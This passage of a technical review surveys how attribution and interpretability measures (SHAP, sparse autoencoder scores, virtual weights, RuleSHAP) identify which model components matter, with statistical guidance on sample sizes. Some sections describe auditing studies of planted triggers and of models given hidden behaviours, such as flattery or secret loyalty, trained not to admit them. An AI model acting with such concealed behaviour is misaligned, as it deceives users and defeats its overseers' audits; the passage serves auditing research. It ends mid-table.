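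| Probe | Latents | Size, local | Size, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Nonlinear | all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Nonlinear | active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When all candidates were included, the local scores predicted effect sizes much better than the global scores did. Among the active latents this advantage disappeared, and for the nonlinear probe the global scores did clearly better. A high global score thus seems to partly indicate how much a latent matters when it is active, but it does not show whether the latent is active on a given input.

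The local scores kept their advantage for direction, but their correlations are only 0.09 and 0.14. The gap is partly due to negative global correlations, which could have arisen by chance. All 100 sentences share the same global scores, so a chance error in those scores would recur in every sentence.

Another test made known changes to sentences. When the researchers added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, a latent whose activation had changed got a higher SHAP score than a randomly chosen latent 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. Yet the language model's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. The researchers suspect that a deletion shifts many latents slightly, and none enough to stand out.

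### From association to intervention

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* examines why a score based on natural inputs can fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Researchers often select latents by how closely their activations correlate with some behaviour, then steer or ablate them. The paper proves that this correlation does not, in general, determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

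Its simplest example has two features that are always equal, so every input has the form $(X, X)$. The model outputs the second feature. A probe fitted to the first feature alone fits the output perfectly with a slope of 1, which implies that raising the first feature by one would raise the output by one. But changing the first feature alone has no effect. The data can't reveal this, because a model that outputs the first feature would behave identically on every natural input. The two models differ only on inputs where the features are unequal, which only an intervention can create.

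For a real network, the gradient supplies the missing information. The paper compares predictions from gradients with predictions from linear probes in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. It breaks the gap between the two predictions into three parts:

- The slope that a probe fits across different prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity to a small change on each prompt.
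- Other activations vary together with the latent on natural prompts, while the intervention changes only the latent. The example with two equal features is of this kind.
- For ablation, the size of the change varies between prompts, and the model may be more sensitive on prompts where the change is large.

For latents that one discovery method had selected, the effect predicted by the gradient was typically 3% to 5% of that predicted by the probe. When the researchers ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe's figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as a miss. The probes read only the last token. In three of the models, the gradient predicted a real effect for about a third of the selected latents where the probe predicted almost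 none, mostly because those latents never fired on that token.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. According to the paper, this example was chosen after the results were seen.

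Gradients predicted the effects of steering well up to about the largest activation that a latent reached naturally, but at five times that level the predictions were off by more than half for most latents. As with GradSAE, the test favours a score that approximates the effect being measured. It is therefore better for a reviewer to compute attributions for the model's own output and the intervention of interest, and to use scores from a separate probe to find candidates.

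### Components that matter for every task

Even when ablation confirms that a high-scoring component matters for a task, the model may rely on it for every task, not just the one tested. Li and Subramani ablated the high-scoring attention heads and blocks for each of six tasks and measured the drop in accuracy on all six. With scores from Integrated Gradients, ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

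The overlap between the sets explains the result. Overlap here is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either set. With Integrated Gradients, the sets for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the two attribution methods' sets for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of task.

Components can score highly on most examples and still matter little. In one task involving Boolean logic, the same components kept appearing near the top, but removing them did only slightly more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. A claim that a model relies on a component *for* a task therefore needs controls with both random components and other tasks.

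### Virtual weights

Connections can also have misleading scores. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so it is small enough to measure very thoroughly.

Each part of such a model reads from a shared vector, here with 256 entries, and adds its output to it. Multiplying the matrices along a path gives the direct effect of any unit on any other, for example of the current token on the score of each possible next token. Turner and colleagues call this a *virtual weight*. They replaced the model's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and obtained about 331 million virtual weights.

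These virtual weights all pass through the same 256 entries, so when training strengthens a useful connection, it also changes others. Some of the weights are therefore side effects that do nothing useful or even harm the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues call them interference weights.

Earlier work at Anthropic tried to filter out such weights with two averages. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies a virtual weight by statistics on how its source and target are active together, and target-weighted ERA (TWERA) counts the target's activity more heavily. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Both averages measure attribution inside the model, so they indicate an effect on the output only if large internal effects carry through to it.

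The new study measures the output and the loss directly. A weight's *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when someone removes it. These correspond to output reliance and loss reliance. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of next token $j$, the formulas are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr]$$

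$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\bigr) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}[j \text{ is the correct token}]\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. Effectiveness approximates how far the model's probabilities move when the weight is gone. It depends on what the model predicts but not on which token is correct.

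### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to follow "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set.

The formulas show what happens to such a weight. The numbers below are invented and apply to inputs where "IN" is the current token, so $s = 1$. The last column is for a token that the model predicts ten times too often.

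| | "E" | "utions" | An overpredicted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in the model | 20% | 0.01% | 20% |
| How often it is correct | 20% | never | 2% |
| Effectiveness | 0.32 | 0.00045 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness | +0.21 | −0.0001 | −0.15 |

"utions" has the largest weight, but its effectiveness is about 700 times smaller than that of "E". Other paths in the model make "utions" so improbable that an extra boost hardly matters. Its helpfulness must be negative because the term that rewards correct predictions is always zero. In the real model, this weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and removing it would slightly improve the loss.

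Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

But the overpredicted token has the same effectiveness as "E" and does real harm, so effectiveness can't distinguish the two. Turner and colleagues found such cases in the weights from a feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights favoured tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved those down, but the most effective weights still included both harmful and helpful ones.

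### Pruning by effectiveness

The researchers then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The unpruned model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

Removing weights by raw size did much more damage at every level. Low effectiveness is therefore fairly good evidence that the model can do without a weight, even when the weight is large and many others are removed at the same time.

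High effectiveness is weaker evidence that the model relies on a weight. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness reliably. The most effective weights in their sample were all helpful, and in each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle range. Only about half of a random sample of 7,765 weights had a positive average effect, although the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the others.

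A high score is therefore strongest as evidence of reliance at the very top of a ranking by effect on the output. Training tends to correct a connection that moves the predictions a lot in the wrong direction, and is much less likely to correct one that barely moves them. This argument applies to the average loss on the training data, so it doesn't rule out a connection that is harmful only on rare inputs.

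The measurements may be hard to repeat on other models. Computing helpfulness for every weight needed too much computation even for this model, and Turner and colleagues say that their metrics do not scale well to the largest models. They think that substitutes needing less computation, such as the averages ERA and TWERA, should be developed further, and they report that effectiveness gives results quite similar to a version of ERA.

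## Can these measures find a behaviour planted in a model?

For most models, nobody knows which components matter, so it is hard to check whether a global measure identifies them correctly. Researchers can get around this by planting a behaviour. If they train a classifier to recognise zebras by a watermark, a good measure should rank the watermark highly.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. A reviewer needs to know which features influence the prediction, but this is hard to establish for natural data because replacing a removed feature can create unrealistic inputs. Planting a signal in the training data doesn't establish this either, since the model may not learn the signal.

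Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore checked their models by adding the planted signal to inputs that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes, then counting how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They treated a model as reliant on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

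### Known and unknown signals

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used a similarity score, which is 1 for identical maps, to compare attribution maps for single images with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal.

On X-rays of hands, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for models that relied on the tag, but it also scored 0.46 for models that ignored it. A map that seems to expose a shortcut may therefore be a false alarm. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

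The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. It was 3 with attribution maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible signals. Only TCAV, a method that tests concepts the user names in advance, led people to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, and only when they had been warned.

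Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible signal that someone already suspects, but are ineffective at detecting unknown ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals too. The distinction between suspected and unknown signals also matters for global measures, because a ranking can only include components that someone has defined.

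### How the RuleSHAP study planted its triggers

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) tested global measures on five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model wrote explanations of topics related to climate, health and gender equality, from 4,179 topics for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller Llama.

Attribution methods need numbers, so each model first rated its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as how common, controversial, technical or positive a topic is in online text. Sovrano also turned each explanation into seven numbers. Software measured length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and a language model judged framing, information overload and oversimplification.

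He then planted behaviours with three sets of conditional instructions.

| Set | Condition on the topic's ratings | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | commonality of 4 or less | write a single sentence; otherwise write several paragraphs |
| Conjunctive | commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more | write several paragraphs; if positivity is at least 4, also use subjective, negative framing |
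| Non-convex | as in the conjunctive set, plus a separate condition that interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5 | as in the conjunctive set, plus convoluted language for the separate condition |

The last set is called non-convex because its new condition holds for ratings of 1, 3 and 5 but not for 2 and 4. Each trigger can affect several outputs, and Sovrano counts each combination of a trigger and an affected output as one pair to recover. This gives 3 pairs with one condition, 5 conjunctive pairs and 6 non-convex pairs, or 14 in total.

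A program added the instruction to the prompt whenever the stored ratings met the condition. The models' weights did not change, and the language model never had to recognise the trigger itself. The study therefore tests whether a method can recover a rule from inputs and outputs, not whether it can find something a network has learned.

### Mean reciprocal rank

Sovrano scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Let $G$ be the set of planted pairs, and let $r(g)$ be the position of the first extracted rule that exactly matches pair $g$. With a cut-off at position $k$,

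$$\mathrm{MRR@}k = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{\mathbf{1}[r(g)\le k]}{r(g)}$$

Suppose a method ranks the right rule first for one of three planted pairs and fourth for another, and never finds the right rule for the third. Its MRR@10 is (1 + ¼ + 0) / 3, or 0.42. Its MRR@1 is ⅓, because only first places count at this cut-off.

An exact match needs the right output, the right dimensions and equivalent thresholds. SHAP ranks dimensions instead of producing rules, so Sovrano gave it credit for ranking *any* relevant dimension highly. This is much easier, since a random ranking would put a relevant dimension first 18% of the time if two of the 11 were relevant.

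### What the methods recovered

Global SHAP had an MRR@1 of 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model. These figures are consistent with 12 pairs, one of which has a single condition, rather than 14 pairs, three of which do. If there were 12 pairs, SHAP ranked commonality first for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but only seventh of 11 for the smaller Llama, even though commonality was the only trigger.

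The planted behaviour may have been weak in the smaller Llama. Sovrano measured how strongly commonality and length were related using distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects curved relationships. The correlation was 0.15 for the smaller Llama and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. But the behaviour was still detectable in the smaller Llama, because RuleSHAP, the method Sovrano proposes, recovered two of the three one-condition pairs there.

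The next table compares RuleSHAP with RuleFit. Over five models there are 70 pairs, and the counts follow from the published scores.

| Method | One condition | Conjunctive | Non-convex | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 8 of 25 (0.32) | 8 of 30 (0.27) | 22 of 70 (0.314) |
| RuleSHAP | 10 of 15 (0.67) | 18 of 25 (0.72) | 12 of 30 (0.40) | 40 of 70 (0.571) |

Most of RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit comes from outputs judged by a language model. On the pairs with measured outputs, such as length, RuleSHAP ranked the right rule first for 22 of 30 and RuleFit for 17. On the pairs with judged outputs, RuleSHAP did so for 18 of 40 and RuleFit for 5. Sovrano treats the judged outputs as supplementary because the judge may be biased, so the smaller gap on measured outputs is probably the safer estimate.

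The non-convex score of 0.40 also needs careful interpretation, because some of the six pairs concern length and subjectivity, whose triggers are unchanged from the conjunctive set. Only the condition on interdisciplinarity has gaps ("1, 3 or 5"), which a single rule made of upper and lower limits can't express. RuleSHAP still has a perfect score for GPT-4o on the measured outputs, including reading difficulty, which this condition affects, so it is unclear what counted as an exact match there.

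### Finding the triggered inputs

A rule can identify the right inputs but still count as a miss because it doesn't exactly match the correct rule. For example, if a method added "and technicality is 4 or less" to a correct rule, the result might fire on nearly the same topics. Sovrano reports that most misses were near misses of this kind, with at least one wrong condition or threshold.

He therefore also measured the correlation between two yes-or-no columns, one for whether the extracted rule fires and one for whether the planted trigger applies. A correlation of 1 means the columns are identical. The median over the models was 0.76 for RuleSHAP's top rule and 0.75 for RuleFit's. With the top ten rules combined, it was 0.83 for RuleSHAP and 0.82 for RuleFit.

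The two methods were thus almost equally good at finding the affected inputs. RuleSHAP's advantage is that it states the condition. This matters to a reviewer who wants to know why those inputs are affected, but much less to one who only wants to flag them.

### How RuleSHAP uses global attributions

Like RuleFit, RuleSHAP takes its rules from many small decision trees, but it uses global attributions to steer the process:

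1. Compute SHAP values for every topic. Give each dimension a score equal to its mean absolute attribution plus the standard deviation of its absolute attributions, and divide by the sum of the scores to get weights.
2. Build decision trees that consider about one dimension at each level, and choose dimensions with high weights more often.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the resulting rules to the output. The penalty on a rule's coefficient is smaller if the dimensions in the rule have high weights.
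4. Rank the surviving rules by the absolute size of their coefficients.

SHAP requires the output that would result if some ratings were at the baseline, which is close to the lowest observed rating on every dimension. Nobody can change how common a topic is and query the model again, so Sovrano used the outputs for the most similar real topics. This avoids combinations of ratings that never occur, but makes the SHAP values depend on how close the nearest topic is.

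Adding the standard deviation favours dimensions whose effects are large but uneven. In the running example, A's absolute attribution is 0.5 on every input, so its standard deviation is zero. The standard deviation is 0.9 for B and 0.995 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of the total | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.095 |
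| Share of the total | 17.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% |

C's share rises from 11% to 39%, so tree-building would consider it much more often. Sovrano describes the sum as an upper bound on a dimension's importance. He chose it because it ranked the planted triggers' dimensions better than the mean or the maximum. But he used the same triggers to evaluate RuleSHAP, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

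The tree-building step matters most. Without its weights, the number of exact matches in first place fell from 40 to 13 out of 70, below RuleFit's 22. Removing the weighted penalty alone reduced it to 33.

The last step drops the part of RuleFit's importance formula that depends on coverage. Sovrano objects that this part lowers the importance of rules with very low or very high coverage, although a planted trigger may affect only a few inputs. If C fired on one input in 1,000, it would rank last by RuleFit importance but still first by its coefficient of 10. Rare triggers can still be missed after this change, because they need large coefficients, which the penalty in the third step discourages. Ranking by coefficient alone can also promote a rule that fits a few unusual inputs by chance.

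### How hard the test was

The biggest simplification is that every trigger used dimensions from the list of 11. If the trigger had been the name of a particular company, no ranking of commonality, positivity and the other dimensions could have identified it. At best, a method could have found a dimension correlated with the company. Sovrano acknowledges that a reviewer has to supply such a list in advance, based on a guess about the behaviour.

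The triggers were also simple, as the conjunctive conditions combined at most two dimensions. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Sovrano says the benchmark is not evidence that current methods solve complex behavioural auditing.

RuleSHAP also returned far more rules than a person could check one by one, between 943 and 2,316 per model, although this was 12% fewer in total than RuleFit. A real reviewer would also have no list of planted triggers to show which rules are right. Shorter lists are not necessarily better, as ordinary decision trees returned 648 to 1,058 rules and recovered no trigger exactly.

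RuleSHAP also finds patterns in models without planted instructions. The smaller Llama, for example, gave more subjective explanations of dense, uncommon and negative topics. When Sovrano added an instruction to be objective on the 173 topics that met one such rule, average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The drop shows that the instruction works on those topics, but not that the rule's conditions caused the subjectivity. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them by changing the inputs.

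### Shortcuts that a network learned

Other researchers plant shortcuts in training data, so that the network has to learn them. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) did this in *GRAFT* for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They added a yes-or-no feature that was present on 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the nodes in other classes, and trained a new network. They then averaged absolute Integrated Gradients attributions over ten varied nodes per class. Across 11 combinations of dataset and network type, the planted feature ranked first in nine and second or third in the other two.

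Mean absolute attribution does well here, but the test favours it because the feature is present on almost every node in its class. Sahoo and Mishra concede that counting features would find it too, but argue that gradients also show that the network uses the feature. This is correct for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, which gives exactly zero to a feature that does not affect the network's output.

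In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) varied how common the shortcut was by putting watermarks on different shares of the zebra pictures in a training set of horses and zebras. For each network, they averaged the attribution of named image parts, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, over a set of test images.

The watermark stood out in the attributions once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Adding watermarks to the test images hardly changed accuracy until that share passed 25%, so attribution revealed the shortcut at a lower share than accuracy did. This could be useful in practice, since previous research had found watermarks on about 20% of the horse pictures in a widely used dataset.

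But the researchers already knew about the watermark. They had put it on the list of image parts themselves, and every test image they used for the attributions had one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by an added patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights important image regions, could not reveal the cause from a misclassified picture, because the patch was not in it.

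### False alarms

A measure should also give a low score to a planted feature that the model does not use. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests this by adding a feature that correlates with the model's output but leaves its predictions unchanged. One such feature was a bright pixel in the corner of images from one class. The paper compares four methods, including Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values, and several of them give incorrect attributions.

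However, a network could respond to the pixel even if its predictions stay the same, because its score could move a little without crossing the decision threshold, as happens with component A. An attribution to the pixel would then be correct for the score, even though the pixel does not affect the decision. A test for false alarms therefore has to check the same output that the attributions explain.

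### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (2026) is a test closer to a real audit. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set measures how useful those tools are.

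Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only use the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. The benchmark doesn't isolate any of the four global measures, so it can't rank them. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made detection harder still.

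## Which inputs, and how many, does a reviewer need?

Every global measure describes a component's behaviour on one review sample, so a different sample can change the component's score, frequency or coverage even if the model stays the same.

Suppose the system in the running example handles routine applications and referrals. The components act as before on routine applications, but on referrals, B acts on only 2% of inputs and C on 8%. The table gives the mean absolute attributions.

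| Sample | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine applications only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.45 | A, C, B |
| Referrals only | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.8 | C, A, B |

C overtakes B when referrals make up more than 21% of the sample, and overtakes A at 57%. A reviewer who takes equal numbers of both types will therefore rank C between A and B, but that mix may never occur in use. It is safer to score each type separately and weight the results by how common each type is in use.

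### Background data

SHAP also needs background data, the dataset that supplies values for absent features. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how the choice of background changes attributions, using a model that adds up its features. With zeros as the background, each feature's attribution equals its value. With 100 points drawn evenly between 0 and 10, each attribution is the feature's value minus about 5. The attribution for a feature with a value of 5 then drops from 5 to about 0, while the attribution for a feature with a value of 1 goes from 1 to about −4, so their order by absolute size reverses.

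A background sample from the right population can still give unreliable rankings if it is too small. Suppose a reviewer of the running example draws 100 background inputs at random from the same population as the review sample. With probability 37%, C acts on none of them and its score is 0.1. If C acts on three, its score is 0.394. B scores higher than A only if B acts on at least nine of the 100, which happens in about two-thirds of draws, so chance decides which component ranks first. Explaining more inputs would not help, because they would all share the same background error.

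*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background datasets gave more stable SHAP values and rankings. It recommends using as much background data as possible, perhaps the whole training set. The study covers only one dataset and one model, but one would expect averaging over more data to increase stability.

### A bootstrap interval

The explained inputs are also usually a sample from a larger population. The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary between such samples:

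1. Compute the attribution matrix once, with one row for each of the $n$ inputs.
2. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute every component's mean absolute attribution and rank.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each score as a 95% interval.

Drawing whole rows keeps the attributions for each input together, so the same draws also show how often two components swap ranks.

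For the 1,000 inputs of the running example, the interval is about 0.25 to 0.36 for B and 0.04 to 0.17 for C. A's absolute attribution is always 0.5, so its interval has no width. C's interval is wide relative to its score because it depends on only ten inputs. If a component always has the same size of effect and acts on a fraction $p$ of the population, the standard error of its score, as a share of the score, is

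$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

This is 31% for C. Reducing it to 10% would take about 9,900 inputs.

The bootstrap can only reuse values already in the sample. A sample of 200 independent inputs misses C with probability $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. C's score is then 0, and its interval runs from 0 to 0, which looks like a very precise estimate.

Sample estimates are less reliable when effects are rarer and larger. Suppose a component adds 1,000 on one input in 10,000, which gives it a true score of 0.1, the same as C's. A sample of 1,000 inputs misses the effect 90% of the time. If the sample includes one such input, the estimated score is 1, ten times the true value, with an interval from 0 to 3. A reviewer should therefore report the number of non-zero attributions and the largest one alongside the interval.

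### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap over inputs treats the model as fixed. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that inference from local Shapley values does not include uncertainty in the trained model. A model trained on different data might produce a different ranking, and adding review inputs would not reveal this. This limitation is acceptable if the reviewer is judging one finished model, but not if the claim is about the world rather than the model.

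Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address claims about the world by estimating the mean absolute SHAP value of the true average outcome for each input, which a trained model only approximates. They say no earlier method gave confidence intervals for this quantity. Computing the score from a trained model and treating it as an ordinary average does not work, because the model's errors bias the result. This bias becomes negligible only if the errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which flexible models cannot achieve.

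Their estimator adds correction terms for the errors in the model and in the SHAP values. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual corrections fail, so Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that gets closer to the absolute value as the sample grows.

Absolute values also cause bias when software estimates the SHAP values of a fixed model by sampling. Suppose a feature's true attribution is always zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. As the number of inputs grows, the mean absolute attribution approaches about $0.8\sigma$ instead of zero. More inputs only narrow the interval around this wrong value, so the reviewer has to use more samples per explanation to reduce the bias.

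### Zero firings in *n* inputs

When a unit or rule never fires in the sample, its true frequency may still be above zero. If the frequency is $p$, the probability of no firings in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

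If C never fires in 200 inputs, its frequency could still be as high as 1.5%, so the result is consistent with its actual frequency of 1%. A reviewer needs 299 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing C fire at least once. Ruling out frequencies above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs with no firings.

The bound also applies to mean absolute attribution if the size of a single attribution has a known limit $M$. If a component's attribution is zero on all $n$ inputs, its true score is at most about $3M/n$. For C, with $M = 10$ and 200 inputs, that is 0.15. Without such a limit, the component's attribution on an unseen input could be any size.

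A single claim about many components needs a higher limit. For 95% confidence about all $m$ components at once, the 3 becomes $\ln(m/0.05)$, which is 12.7 for an autoencoder with 16,384 latents.

The calculation assumes independent inputs, but tokens from one document share a topic, a language and often an author. Suppose a latent fires only in court opinions, on 10% of their tokens, and a reviewer finds no firings in 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Treating the 100,000 tokens as independent gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the firing rate. But the reviewer has only 100 independent documents, so up to 3% of documents could be court opinions. The latent could then fire on 0.3% of all tokens, a hundred times that limit.

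The documents are therefore the units to count, and a bootstrap should draw whole documents. The same applies to customers who submit several applications and to templates used to write many prompts. The 200 prompts in Sarkar and Deka's study contained up to 102,400 tokens, but a latent that fired on none of those prompts could still fire on 1.5% of prompts.

A reviewer who already knows which outputs matter can study them with fewer inputs by oversampling them. In the running example, a sample of 100 flagged and 900 unflagged inputs contains 100 inputs on which C acts instead of ten. C's plain average over this sample would be 1, but weighting the two groups by their true shares gives 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1. Oversampling does not help with a behaviour that nobody suspects.

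### The φ-table

Kim and colleagues proposed the φ-table in December 2025. It adds linear regression coefficients to a SHAP ranking to show the direction of each feature's effect. The regression uses only the top $k$ features, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each coefficient has a confidence interval.

Fidelity and stability describe the whole table. *Fidelity* here is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces, whereas for rule sets it was the share of matching answers. *Stability* is measured by redrawing the inputs with replacement, refitting the regression, and calculating how far the coefficients move relative to their overall size.

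In a synthetic test with known answers, the regression always gave the right sign for features with a truly linear effect, but 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained random forests on generated outcomes for seven real datasets. The intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time for six datasets, but only 75% for California Housing.

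They also trained random forests on the original outcomes. The table shows four of the seven datasets. A direction counts as clear if the coefficient's interval excludes zero.

| Dataset | Selected features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Average movement of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 100% | 0.98 | 1% |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.78 | 65% |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 100% | 0.63 | 8% |
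| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.40 | 13% |

Fidelity is higher on California Housing than on Airfoil Self-Noise, but the coefficients are much less stable. Correlated features can cause this. For example, if a model adds two features with a correlation of 0.99, a regression reproduces its output perfectly, but a small error in the estimated relation between features and output can grow a hundredfold in the coefficients.

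Fidelity can also show that a ranking has omitted an important feature. In the running example with a baseline of zero, a two-feature φ-table would contain A and B. If the features are the contributions themselves and A varies independently of the others, the table's fidelity would be only about 0.50, because C accounts for half of the variation in the score.

The φ-table still has no interval for the mean absolute SHAP value. Kim and colleagues also say that its intervals do not adjust for the selection of features. A reviewer can partly account for this selection by repeating the ranking in every bootstrap draw and reporting how often each feature reaches the top $k$.

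### Subgroups and regions

An average over the whole sample may not describe any of its subgroups well. The simplest remedy is to compute the measures separately for groups chosen in advance, such as languages or customer types. Each group then needs enough inputs of its own. If there are no firings in a subgroup of 50 inputs, the true activation frequency for that subgroup could still be as high as about 6%.

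Splitting the attribution matrix by group may not be enough, because each group's attributions can depend on the other groups through the baseline. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions for two models that behave identically around the input. Its method simulates a feature's absence with small random changes around the input, and measures how much fixing a feature reduces the variation in the output.

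Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that the problem exists even with independent features and exact calculations. Their example is a model that switches between two formulas:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

All features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When $x_6$ is negative, the output does not depend on $x_3$. But in half of the orders used to calculate Shapley values, $x_3$ is added before $x_6$, so the calculation averages over both formulas and $x_3$ contributes half of its value. Its Shapley value is therefore $x_3/4$, while that of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and $x_3$ is 0.9, the unused feature $x_3$ gets a larger Shapley value (0.225) than the used feature $x_1$ (0.15).

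Each Shapley value is still correct as a comparison with the whole population, in which half of the inputs use $x_3$, but it misleads someone who wants to know which features the model used for this input. Amoukou and Brunel prove a similar result for other models made of linear pieces, and report that LIME also has trouble identifying the features in use.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, finds groups of inputs for which the same features matter:

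1. Fit one predictor with all features, and one more without each feature in turn.
2. For each input, record how much the error rises without each feature.
3. Cluster the inputs by these rises in error.
4. Average the rises within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation for every input in it. A new input joins the cluster whose members are closest to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also clustered inputs by importance, but they used shares of local attributions, which can already contain the error that R-LOCO is designed to avoid.

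Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models. For each input, they counted how many of the features in use were among the top-ranked ones, excluding the features that control the switch.

| Model | R-LOCO | Same measure without clusters | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as above | 97% | 50% | 41% | 53% |
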